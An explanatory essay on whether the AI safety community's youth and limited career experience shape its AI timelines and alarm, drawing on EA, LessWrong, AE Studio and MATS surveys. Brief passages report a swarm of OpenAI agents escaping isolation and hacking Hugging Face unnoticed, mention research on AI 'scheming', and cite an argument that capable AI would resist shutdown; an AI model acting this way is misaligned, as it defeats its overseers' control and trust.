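# Youth and limited career experience in the AI safety community, and their effect on its views about AI

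## What the charge of youth and inexperience claims

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy workers, organisers and donors who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and the online and local groups around them. It is small. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about recruitment, puts the number of people working on existential risks from AI (human extinction, or some comparably permanent loss) at between roughly 1,100 and a few thousand. Its members are also young compared with those of most professions, and many have never had a long career in industry or government. Some critics think this explains why the community expects powerful AI so soon and fears it so much, and why some of its plans have gone badly, and some members partly agree.

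Two overlapping movements supplied many of the AI safety community's people and much of its money. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good with limited resources, and its donors now dominate the funding of AI safety work outside the AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one foundation with EA ties, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main funder), has put more than $205 million into AI safety since January 2024. The rationalist community, which wants to help people overcome their biases, gathered around LessWrong, a forum where many of the arguments about AI risk were first developed. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as the founder of the rationalist movement and the godfather of the "doomer" camp.

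People in these circles often compare their "timelines" and their "p(doom)". Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most cognitive work. They are called "short" if that is within about ten years of the estimate. P(doom) is the probability a person gives to AI leading to catastrophe.

### Who makes the charge

Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, came close to making the charge of youth and inexperience in July 2023. He had helped design a freshman course on human extinction and expected his students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some were more focused on rogue AI. In Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), he complained that the field's online forums cut out the academic world and skip expert vetting. The story's sharpest phrases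 for the charge, "dorm-room musings" and "leadership roles for inexperienced graduates", are the reporter's.

The plainest statement of the charge from inside the movement is *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* (Bar, 2025), posted on the EA Forum on 14 March 2025. Ronen Bar had just been to an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the average age looked to him like the mid-20s (attendees who answered the organisers' feedback survey averaged 30). He thought the movement was missing the power, wisdom and diversity that older people could bring, but he did not say that youth had made anyone wrong about AI.

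*EA needs Life-Veterans and “Less Smart” people* is harsher. It argues that EA came into its money at 25 and should have done so at 35. It was written after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors.

James Poulos, a host at The Blaze, wrote in September 2026 that millennials have turned out to be "Millenarians", people who expect a catastrophe to transform everything. His evidence includes the birth years of Dario Amodei of Anthropic (1983) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (1985). Poulos is blaming a generation rather than the young, since both men are in their forties and Poulos, born in 1979, is only four years older than Amodei.

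Few critics argue outright that the AI safety community is wrong because its members are young and inexperienced, so the full argument has to be pieced together from related remarks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Donald Trump have attacked the community as "doomers", a criticism of its message rather than its members' age. Transformer criticizes its members for funding, dating and reviewing one another. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, comes closer in Time's *Yann LeCun*, where he calls people who say AI is unsafe "naive" and compares the problem to making jet engines reliable, which takes engineering expertise. But his criticism applies to anyone without that expertise, whatever their age.

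### Three claims and what they need

Assembled, it comes to three claims, and each could be true without the others.

Youth shortens people's AI timelines, most likely because of what they remember. Singal recalls that for decades AI lagged behind what some futurists had predicted, and people who lived through that can weigh those disappointments against the next announcement. Someone who turned twenty in 2022 has seen almost nothing but progress. Whether this makes the younger person's forecast worse depends on which period is the better guide to the next ten years of AI, and the forecaster's age doesn't settle that.

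The charge claims that youth raises alarm, meaning how likely, and how bad, a person thinks a catastrophe would be. Alarm is different from timelines, since someone can expect human-level AI in three years and look forward to it. The usual explanation is temperament and stage of life. Many of the student organisers in the Anchorage Daily News story saw advanced AI as the Manhattan Project of their generation, and a young person with no dependants is freer to take up a mission. But feeling alarm is different from acting on it. Matthew Khoriaty, who was at a picnic held halfway between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for an AI safety fellowship at a third of that, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). Somebody with a mortgage and two children might share his fear but take the Amazon job, so counting the people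 at the picnic would leave out some who are just as alarmed.

Another claim is that inexperience produces naive strategy, which concerns work history more than age. The Life-Veterans post argues that EA's leaders would investigate a new billionaire exhaustively if one turned up tomorrow, so their failure to do so with Bankman-Fried must have come from lack of experience. As it stands, the inference is weak. People of any age learn from a disaster, and it remains open whether a board of fifty-year-olds would have looked harder at him beforehand. Patrick Gruban, who came to EA at 40, describes a more specific mechanism in a reply to Bar. He says experienced recruits sometimes find that their expertise counts for little in organisations whose leaders have hardly led anything before. Those organisations then have experienced advice available but don't use it.

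Critics who call the community's strategy naive should also say which part of the community and which decision they mean. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might infer.

All three claims rest on the same chain of premises:

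- The community is young, or inexperienced, in whichever sense the claim requires.
- That youth or inexperience changes what people think, so that the same people, older or with another career behind them, would think something else.
- The change is an error.

Critics tend to spend little time on the last of these. Youth might make people reckless, or it might make them quicker to see that the world has changed, and Bar himself lists openness to changing occupation among the benefits of youth. If a survey found that people under 30 had timelines ten years shorter than those of people over 50, either group could be wrong.

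The causal premise is hard to establish because the view may have come first. Open Philanthropy began to prioritise existential risks from AI in 2016. According to the Anchorage Daily News, it then tried to draw students into the field in the hope that they would go on to work at leading companies, and by 2023 it was paying some undergraduate organisers as much as $80,000 a year. Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old who had started Stanford's AI alignment group, wrote in his plan that the group would put students first and avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". In this account, a foundation already held the view when it recruited students to it. This is called selection, the process by which people who already hold a view are more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer on its behalf. Selection can fill a movement with worried young people even if their youth didn't cause their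 worry.

### Four ways to be young or inexperienced

In 2026, a 24-year-old researcher who has worked in AI safety for four years might expect human-level AI by 2030, while a 50-year-old government official who took up AI a month ago might expect it around 2060. Both could be called inexperienced, and at least four explanations could account for the gap between their forecasts.

The difference could be an age effect, meaning that it is due to how old people are. In that case, the researcher's forecasts should grow more cautious simply because the researcher gets older.

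The link between youth and views about AI could be a cohort effect, caused by when people were born or trained. A researcher who started work around the time ChatGPT came out may still hold the expectations of that period at retirement.

It could come from career experience, meaning years of professional work of any kind. The official has perhaps 27 such years and has seen many projects run late.

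The gap could instead come from field tenure, the years a person has spent on AI or AI safety itself. By that measure the researcher is more senior, with four years to the official's one month. If tenure causes the gap, the official's views should move towards the researcher's after some time working on the subject.

A period effect, caused by when the question was asked, can't explain this gap, since both answered on the same day. Period effects matter a great deal in comparisons of surveys from different years, because a person who gave one forecast in 2019 and another in 2026 was judging very different AI systems.

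These effects are difficult to separate because age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. In a single survey, everyone of a given age belongs to the same birth cohort, so analysts cannot distinguish an age effect from a cohort effect, however much data the survey collects. Repeating the survey only partly helps, because the date changes as people age. Analysts can separate the effects of age, cohort and date only by adding an outside assumption, such as that one of them is zero.

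Experience is easier to study, because some people have unusual combinations of age and experience. Gruban was 50 when he replied to Bar, with a long career and about ten years' acquaintance with EA. Comparing enough people like him with newcomers of the same age could show something about the effect of familiarity with the movement.

David Reinstein, also replying to Bar, applied the distinction between age and cohort to membership rather than opinion. Many people come to EA through university groups, which favours recent cohorts because those groups have existed for only a decade or so. He also suspected that age itself has an effect, because giving up income is harder with children to support and a senior person may not enjoy taking direction from people half their age. If he is right, the community could grow older as its early members age, even if it recruits as it does now.

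### Where a view comes from and whether it is true

Even if a researcher holds short timelines because she is 24, she could still be right. The origin of her belief doesn't determine whether AI will match humans by 2030. Inferring that a belief is false from its disreputable origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

People who are neither young nor inexperienced have given the same warning. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Fortune (2026) noted that "more senior and more credentialed people" had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, in the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, who is in his eighties, was arranging a briefing for colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". This does not make the warning true, but a critic who dismisses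 Coxon because he is young still has to address it.

The origin of a belief still matters when a listener can't check the reasoning and has to rely on the person. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful forecasters announce "AI within ten years" 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. A listener who starts at even odds and hears one such forecaster announce it should move to 80 percent, because these forecasters are four times as likely to say it when it is true. Now suppose that youth makes people readier to announce it either way, so that they do so 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent when it is false. They are then only one and a half times as likely to say it when it is true, and the listener should move only to 60 percent. If youth made people announce it regardless of the facts, the listener should stay at 50 percent.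 This kind of bias makes a forecast weaker evidence but doesn't make it evidence for the opposite view, so the listener has no reason to drop below 50 percent.

A second reason to give views less weight is that the people who hold them learned them from one another. If fifty researchers read the same forum posts, their agreement is weaker evidence than fifty independent judgments would be. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming" in AI systems (an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), which warns that a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" may over-interpret what they see. That warning is about researchers' motives and close ties, so it would apply at any age. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for better experiments.

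These discounts matter more for claims that rest on the speaker's judgement. A listener can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but an AI timeline is mostly judgement, so there is more reason to care whose it is.

### The opposite charge

Experience can mislead too. People who have spent thirty years learning what AI cannot do may be slow to notice when that changes, and their standing may discourage others from correcting them. Planck's principle, a well-known version of this idea, holds that new scientific ideas win because their older opponents die, not because anyone persuades them.

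In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander criticises an eminent sceptic, the psychologist Steven Pinker. He writes that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI systems would get much more intelligent than they already were. The examples in a 2022 debate included a model that could not add one trophy to two trophies, though its successor could. In 2023 Pinker pointed to systems that failed to work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander is a party to the dispute and chose the examples, but repeated doubts that the next model overtakes are what we would expect if the opposite charge were true.

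Edwards's record is mixed by the same standard. Asked in 2023 whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, he said it was "not happening" because too many humans would be in the loop for the next 20 or 30 years. Singal recounts that three years later a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, coordinated with one another and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face contacted it. The incident fell far short of ending humanity, but it counts against his claim about humans in the loop. Edwards had already shifted somewhat by the 2023 interview, in which he allowed that ChatGPT had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety.

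Seniority does not determine a person's view of AI risk. The press calls Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun "godfathers" of AI, and in 2023 Hinton and Bengio both warned about what advanced AI could do. According to *Will AI kill everyone?*, LeCun continued to call people who warn of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". He also said that those who are terrified are rarely the ones who build AI models, though Hinton and Bengio seem to be exceptions.

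A 57-year-old commenter on the Life-Veterans post thought young and old people misread each other. In his account, young people dismiss an argument as incoherent when it depends on decades of background they don't have. Exasperated, the older person stops explaining and asks for trust, which sounds to the young like bluster. The commenter said he had both dismissed such arguments and asked for trust in this way.

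Several kinds of evidence bear on this dispute. Surveys of the community record its members' ages and previous work. Polls of the public and of AI researchers can be used to compare timelines and fears across ages and levels of seniority. Historians have studied whether younger scientists accepted new theories sooner than older ones. Publication records show what happens to a field after an eminent figure dies. Psychological research and forecasting tournaments measure how risk-taking and accuracy vary with age and practice. One can also ask whether more experienced people would have made better decisions than the community did, including about FTX.

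## How old community members are and what careers they have had

The best figures on age come from surveys of the two movements around AI safety, EA and the rationalist community. Most respondents work on something other than AI, so their ages are only a rough guide to those of AI safety researchers. A few smaller surveys of the researchers themselves give less detail, but suggest that they are younger than the members of these movements, which many of them came from.

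### Ages in the surrounding movements

EA Survey results go back to 2014, and 2,078 people answered the survey in 2024. Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong's users in most years since 2009. In the December 2023 census, 552 people gave their age, and 274 did so in the census a year later, whose results came out in March 2025. The largest sample comes from readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, whose *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, compares those readers with American adults, using a long-running US survey.

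| Group | Date | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents | 2014 | 27.4 | 25 |
| EA Survey respondents | 2024 | 32.4 | 31 |
| LessWrong census respondents | 2023 | 30.5 | 29 |
| LessWrong census respondents | 2024 | 32 | 31 |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | early 2025 | 37.6 | 40 (probably rounded) |
| US adults | 2024 | 50.0 | 49 |

The average EA survey respondent was five years older in 2024 than in 2014. The average would have risen by ten years if nobody had joined or left, so younger newcomers, and perhaps departures of older members, must have held it down. Of the 2024 respondents, 56.7 percent worked full time and 23.3 percent were students, some of whom also had jobs. Almost 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25.

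The organisers also asked people for their main career strategy. Research was the most common answer at 18.5 percent, followed by "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) at 15 percent, and 14 percent were still deciding. These answers describe plans and don't show past experience, since someone who intends to do research may have worked in banking for twenty years or never had a job.

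LessWrong's users looked a little younger in its 2023 census. Of those who gave an age, 51 percent were under 30 and fewer than 5 percent were 50 or over. A year later the average age was a year and a half higher, more than the one year that ageing alone would add to a fixed group. The number of respondents had halved, from 558 to 279, after the organiser put less effort into advertising the census, and the share who had filled in an earlier census rose from 31 to 52 percent. Much of the apparent ageing therefore probably came from newcomers not hearing about the census. LessWrong held another census in December 2025, but *Surveys*, the site's index of such posts, listed no results for it as of June 2026.

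The long-term trend is clearer. LessWrong's respondents are now several years older than they were in the site's first years, although the exact figure depends on who responds. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the average age was 27 in each census from 2009 to 2014, and 28 in 2016.

Astral Codex Ten's readers are older than either group. Their median age in the public data is 40, but the true median is probably in the late thirties. Alexander rounded every age in that data to the nearest ten to protect people's anonymity, so a median of 40 could mean anything from 35 to about 45. Rounding affects the average of 37.6 much less, because the errors upwards and downwards mostly cancel out.

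### Who answers

All these surveys rely on volunteers. There is no list of EA's members to draw a random sample from, so the organisers of the EA Survey do not know how well their respondents represent the movement. They suspect that less engaged people are less likely to respond.

If the survey underrepresents less engaged people, some of its figures will be distorted more than others. For example, it would overstate how many people in EA do good mainly by working full time on an important cause. In 2024, 42.4 percent of highly engaged respondents said they did, compared with 11.7 percent of the less engaged.

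The direction of the bias is harder to know for age. Suppose half of a community is 25 and half is 40, so the true average is 32.5. If 30 percent of the younger half respond but only 15 percent of the older half do, perhaps because they have less time, the survey average would be 30, which is 2.5 years too low. If the older half respond more reliably, as the 2024 LessWrong census suggests they can, the survey average would be too high.

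Trends are also hard to interpret, because each survey reaches a different set of people. The number of responses to the EA Survey fell by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the organisers found no match in the 2024 data for about three quarters of the 2022 respondents they tried to trace. Those people may have left EA, skipped the survey or used a different email address. A rise in average age could therefore mean that younger members left or that members stayed and grew older. The rise in EA over ten years is clear enough, but a change of a year or two between consecutive surveys means little.

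### People who work on AI safety

The most direct evidence comes from AE Studio, a company whose work includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on the company's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. It ran a similar survey of about 250 people in EA who were not doing technical alignment work.

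Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the EA respondents were over 30. About 40 percent of the researchers had been involved in their field for two years or more, compared with about 65 percent of the EA respondents in theirs. The difference between the groups is more informative than either figure alone, because both surveys went out at the same time, on the same forums and with nearly the same questions. If young forum users were more likely to respond, that should have affected both surveys. The difference suggests that the EA Survey overstates the age of people doing technical safety research.

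A forum commenter who had quit the questionnaire partway through doubted that it had reached the field's established researchers. The commenter expected the sample to lean towards junior people with time to spare, some of them "leading" very small, informal organisations. The survey team replied that about 80 percent of the researchers had funding for their work, that about 75 percent had been doing it for over a year, and that the respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

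The reply shows that most respondents were working researchers, but not whether senior researchers responded as often as junior ones. The list included any employer where at least one person had completed the survey. The team also argued that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work was worth $160 an hour, but that seems a weak incentive for a busy person who can donate without taking the survey.

Training programmes collect better information about people's backgrounds, because applicants have to describe them. MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 people per cohort with mentors in the field. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 40 percent had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40 percent had a master's and 20 percent had a PhD. Four in five therefore had no PhD, the usual qualification for an academic research career, although some may still have been working towards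 one.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) contradicts itself on whether applicants have become more qualified. In its table, the share at doctoral level rose from 20 percent in the sixth cohort to 28 percent in the ninth, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 percent. The conclusions beneath the table give the opposite trend for both groups. The figures for the tenth cohort, which ran in summer 2026, add up to only 75 percent, so they don't help show which is right. The analysis is unsigned and gives no ages.

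MATS also asked alumni in 2025 what they had done after the fellowship. Most of the 123 who replied reported working at an AI safety organisation, but MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged alumni were overrepresented among them. The published results don't cover what alumni had done before the fellowship.

None of these surveys reports how many years people worked in industry or government before they came to AI safety, although the criticism that the community lacks career experience depends on this. The 2024 LessWrong census comes closest. It found that 40 percent of respondents did for-profit work and 3.3 percent worked for a government, but these figures are for current jobs, and only 15 percent of respondents worked or studied in AI.

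Age limits how much work experience someone can have. Someone who left university at 22 and is now 31, the median age in the 2024 EA Survey, can have worked for at most nine years, and a 28-year-old for at most six. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample are too young to have had long careers elsewhere. Age is a weaker guide to the experience of people in their thirties and forties, who may have spent fifteen years in a government department or in a series of EA organisations.

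The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked about previous careers in a survey of people with experience of US government, which it opened on 30 April 2026. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents had served for 20 years or more, and one for 42. Almost half had worked in the defence department and 17 percent in Congress, and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey can't show how common such careers are in the AI safety community, because it covered only people with government experience. It does show that many people with long government careers have worked on AI, and an AI safety organisation that wants such experience could look for it among them.

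### Young compared with whom

American adults are a poor comparison for a working community. Nearly a quarter of those in the US survey had retired, compared with 4 percent of Astral Codex Ten's readers, many of whom live outside the United States. A self-described novice wrote much of the comparison's analysis code with AI assistance. The twelve-year gap between the average ages is too large to result from a coding error, but some of it arises because fewer of the readers are retired.

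A fairer test would compare community members with people who do similar work. It would compare alignment researchers with doctoral students and published researchers in machine learning, or with research staff at AI companies. It would compare people who work on AI policy with legislative staff.

Alignment researchers are probably not unusually young for people in AI research. A student who starts a doctorate at 22 or 23 and finishes in five or six years spends nearly all of it under 30, and doctoral students do much of the research in machine learning. Junior legislative staff are often in their twenties as well. If most people in alignment are under 30, the reason may be that AI researchers in general are young, and a critic who thinks youth distorts the field's judgement should have the same worry about the people building AI systems.

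The comparison is less favourable to the community's leadership. A doctoral student has a supervisor, and a legislative aide works for an elected politician who is often decades older, so the aide doesn't need to have run anything before. In AE Studio's survey, 18 percent of the alignment researchers, or a little over twenty people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. If many of them were also under 30, young people would make more of the decisions in the community than in a university department or a senator's office, even if the junior staff were the same age.

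AE Studio has put its anonymised data online, so anyone can check the ages of those twenty-odd people. But they are a small, self-selected group, and the founder of a three-person project might count the same as somebody running a large laboratory. To test whether inexperienced people lead the field, a researcher would need the ages and previous jobs of directors and senior managers at its main organisations, preferably weighted by the money or staff they control.

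### Why the community is young

Rapid growth would keep the average age down even if nobody preferred young recruits. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical work doubled from 300 to 600, and the number doing non-technical work, such as policy, grew from 100 to 500. A commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations, but the growth rates would still be about right if it missed a similar proportion in both years.

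To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose that nobody leaves, the field grows at a constant rate *g*, and everyone joins at 27, which is about the average age at which people in the 2024 EA Survey first got involved in effective altruism. The average member has then been in the field for 1/*g* years. For the technical side, doubling every three years means that *g* is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 a year, so average tenure would be 4.3 years and the average age about 31. The average age would stay the same for as long as this growth continued, even though each member would be getting older.

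Fivefold growth over three years gives a continuous annual growth rate of *g* = (ln 5)/3, or about 0.54. Average tenure in non-technical posts would then be under two years, and the average age about 29. At least 400 of the 500 non-technical posts in 2025 had been created since 2022, and a previous career in government might be most useful in these posts.

The calculation also offers a check on AE Studio's sample. If technical researchers never left, 63 percent of them should have been in the field for at least two years, but AE Studio found about 40 percent. Turnover, which the calculation leaves out, could explain part of the gap. The rest would fit the commenter's suspicion that junior researchers were more likely to respond.

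The community is young partly because of its growth, but also because it has recruited heavily among students, including through paid campus organisers funded by Open Philanthropy. Half of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had first got involved by the age of 24. The average age was 26.7, because a minority joined much later. Student groups are an important way in, but they can't be the only one, since the typical undergraduate is younger than 24.

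The rationalist community recruits through things to read. In both 2023 and 2024, census respondents most often found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a boy wizard who applies the scientific method. It brought in 28.5 percent of respondents in 2023 and 21.9 percent in 2024. Among those who had been in the community for a year or less in 2024, it still accounted for 19 percent, ten years after its last update. The census organisers did not publish a breakdown of referrals by age, but a future AI researcher seems more likely to discover the community through a Harry Potter story at 17 than at 50.

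Fellowships train people interested in AI safety to become researchers, and their selection methods can favour recent technical training. MATS received 2,210 applications for its tenth cohort and made about 120 offers. For its main empirical track, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35 percent from technical execution (such as software engineering and mathematics) and 15 percent from soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field could therefore score at most 80 percent overall.

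This formula is a sensible way to find people who can start machine learning experiments next month, but it disadvantages someone with fifteen years in another profession, whose experience is likely to be the most distant from machine learning. It does not penalise age, and a 45-year-old machine learning engineer would do well under it. The formula does not apply to MATS's separate tracks for policy and governance.

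Pay has a similar effect. In the summer of 2023, MATS paid its fellows $4,800 a month, or about $58,000 a year, and 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. This may be a normal or even generous income for a recent graduate, but a senior engineer would be taking a large pay cut and would then have to look for a permanent job in a small field. Reinstein's point that children make it harder to give up income fits the little data there is. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 83 percent of respondents had no children.

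The average age in LessWrong's surveys stayed close to 27 for years, until 2016, so older members must have been leaving or no longer responding as younger ones arrived. *2022 Survey Results* compares the site to a college campus and suggests that people probably "age out" of it. If those who leave go on to ordinary careers, the community loses some people who might have become its experienced members, and surveys don't count the experience they gain afterwards.

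### Short timelines as a cause of inexperience

Short timelines could also lead to inexperience, although most versions of the charge assume that inexperience leads to short timelines. For example, two equally able computer science students, both 22, might disagree about when AI will match human researchers. One expects it in about 2060. She does a doctorate, works at a technology company for six years and moves into AI safety at 34. The other expects it in 2031. A six-year doctorate would take up all the time he thinks he has, so he applies for a fellowship and is doing safety research at 23.

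If a survey reached both at the age of 34, the experienced researcher would report long timelines and the inexperienced one would report short timelines. The one who skipped his doctorate would have eleven years in AI safety by then, but no career outside it. In this example, each student's forecast determined how much experience they acquired, and the experience didn't change either student's mind. But someone who saw only the survey results could easily conclude that a career in industry teaches people caution about AI.

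Reverse causation of this kind can explain short careers better than it can explain youth. Beliefs about AI can lead someone to skip a doctorate, but they can affect the community's average age only by changing who joins and when. If people with short timelines join at 23 and people with long timelines wait until 34, those with short timelines will be over-represented among the youngest members, even if age has no effect on anyone's beliefs.

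Khoriaty gave up a job at Amazon for a fellowship, missing out on some years of ordinary engineering experience. It is unclear how many people do the same, or how often AI timelines are the deciding reason. Some would have avoided a job like that anyway because they prefer research, and others take a fellowship because it is their only offer.

In the EA Survey, people who joined effective altruism in its early years did so at about 25 on average, while recent cohorts joined at about 28. The organisers noticed the same upward trend in the 2022 survey. If short timelines were making the community less experienced, one might expect newcomers to be getting younger instead, because many people's timelines have shortened since ChatGPT appeared. The rise in doctoral-level applicants to MATS, if the table is right, is also some evidence against the idea that people increasingly skip doctorates.

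None of this rules out reverse causation. The survey's figures for age at joining cover the whole EA movement, including people who joined to work on global poverty, whose ages tell us nothing about the effect of AI timelines. Urgency could also lead 40-year-olds to leave established careers while keeping 22-year-olds from starting one. The average age at joining would then rise even though more young people were skipping doctorates. MATS's table doesn't distinguish people who have finished a doctorate from those who are partway through one, some of whom may be applying because they no longer want to wait until they finish.

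Another weakness of the ages for early cohorts is that they come only from people who were still answering the survey in 2024. If people who joined EA at 35 in its first years left sooner than those who joined at 21, the early cohorts would look younger at joining than they were. The organisers could test this by comparing the average joining age of one cohort, such as people who joined in 2015, across successive surveys. A fall would mean that older recruits had been leaving or had stopped responding, and that part of the apparent rise from 25 to 28 was not real.

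Even if the rise is real, three years is only a small part of a career. A graduate who joins at 28 has had about six years since university, which is enough for a doctorate or a couple of jobs but not enough to rise very far in a government department. Newcomers are less likely than before to come straight from university, but most still can't have the kind of experience that critics have in mind, for example in the Life-Veterans post.

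Surveying people only once can't show whether their timelines shape their careers, their careers shape their timelines, or both. Researchers would have to ask people for their timelines before they choose between a doctorate, a company job and a fellowship, and then ask again several years later. Timelines would be shaping careers if people with short timelines took the fellowship more often, and careers would be shaping timelines if people who began with the same timelines moved apart after taking different jobs.

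## Whether AI views differ by age and experience

Youth or inexperience can explain the AI safety community's views only if younger or less experienced people think differently about AI. Surveys of AI researchers show little sign that these groups differ on timelines. The evidence on worry about AI is mixed. Junior researchers looked more worried in a 2022 survey, but interviews from the same year found no clear link with age. Within effective altruism, how involved people are in the movement predicts their priorities much better than their age does.

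AI researchers are a useful test case because younger and older researchers know the same technology, and most don't work on AI safety. If youth makes people more alarmed about AI or leads them to expect advanced AI sooner, younger researchers should differ from older ones in these ways.

### Alarm among AI researchers

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and consequences of human-level AI, surveyed a wide range of machine learning researchers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an EA Forum post meant to help the field recruit, compares respondents who had five years' experience or less with the rest. The junior researchers were more sympathetic to safety research and more worried about catastrophe. The difference ran in the same direction on all three of these questions, though it was larger on some than on others:

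- How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now?
- How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power?
- How likely is it that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome?

For the two questions about probability, the post counts how many people answered 5 percent or more. This treats an answer of 5 percent the same as one of 90 percent, and it can make small disagreements around 5 percent look large. In an extreme case, if every senior researcher answered 4 percent and every junior one 5 percent, the measure would show 0 percent of senior researchers and 100 percent of junior ones, though they almost agreed. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, the median answer was exactly 5 percent, so many answers in 2022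 were probably close to 5 percent too.

According to the post, nobody has examined the results rigorously, and they are only a guide to the direction of any differences. Some comparisons rest on more than 100 answers, but the minimum was 30. If about half the people in each of two groups of 100 were above the line, a gap of less than 14 percentage points could easily be chance. With 30 people in each group, that figure rises to 25 points.

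Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and likewise found the less experienced ones more sympathetic. His impression has some value because he heard people's reasons, not just their numbers. But professors may also have felt freer than fellow students to tell him they thought his subject was nonsense, which could explain some of the difference.

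Vael Gates's interviews don't fit this pattern. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. One argument Gates presented was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Researchers' ages had no clear relationship with whether they accepted the arguments or when they expected very capable AI. Those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger.

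Gates estimated each person's age by adding 22 to the years since they finished their undergraduate degree. This underestimates the age of anyone who graduated late, and random errors of this kind make a real relationship between age and views harder to see. A bigger problem is that most interviewees were young. Of the 97, 38 were doctoral students and only three were full professors, and the median estimated age was 30. The interviews allow a comparison between researchers of 26 and 34, but they provide little evidence about the 55-year-olds whom critics of the community have in mind.

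The survey and the interviews also measured different things, so a physicist who moved into machine learning at 38 would count as junior in the AI Impacts analysis but old in Gates's. The survey recorded people's existing opinions, while Gates explained the arguments before asking people to judge them. Gates's team also counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it, even if they raised objections elsewhere in the conversation.

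The more senior interviewees were somewhat more likely to have already heard of AI safety and AI alignment. If the same was true of the people who answered the survey, unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be why its senior researchers were less worried, or why that difference was absent from the interviews, where Gates explained the arguments.

Researchers' opinions were more closely related to their standing than to their age. Those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). An h-index grows over a career, so this may be partly because they were slightly younger. But academics at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates looked at many correlations without correcting for their number, so some of them will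 be flukes. Still, these results are some evidence against the view that alarm is mostly found among people who have achieved little in AI. Some of the field's most eminent researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, share the concern.

### Subfields, industry and cohorts

Junior and senior researchers could hold different views because they work on different subjects. Gates's interviewees in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, tended to be more sympathetic to the risk arguments, and those in computer vision less so. In an invented example where everyone works in one of these two subfields, 60 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and 30 percent of vision researchers accept the arguments, whatever their age. If two thirds of junior researchers and one third of senior researchers work on reinforcement learning, then 50 percent of juniors and 40 percent of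 seniors will accept the arguments. That ten-point gap would come entirely from the difference in subfields.

Comparing junior and senior interviewees within the same subfield could check for this, but 97 interviews are too few, and Gates considered even the simple breakdown by subfield too chaotic to trust.

Critics often say that the AI safety community lacks industry experience. AI researchers in industry do not seem to have longer timelines than academics. The forum post found that they had somewhat shorter ones in the 2022 survey, and Gates found a weak difference in the same direction. The post also reports that academics worried more about existential risk in general, while industry researchers worried more about losing control of AI. Gates looked at the same charts and thought industry researchers were more worried about both, so the difference may be too small to interpret with confidence.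 People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take jobs at AI companies, in which case their timelines would be weak evidence of how working there affects their views.

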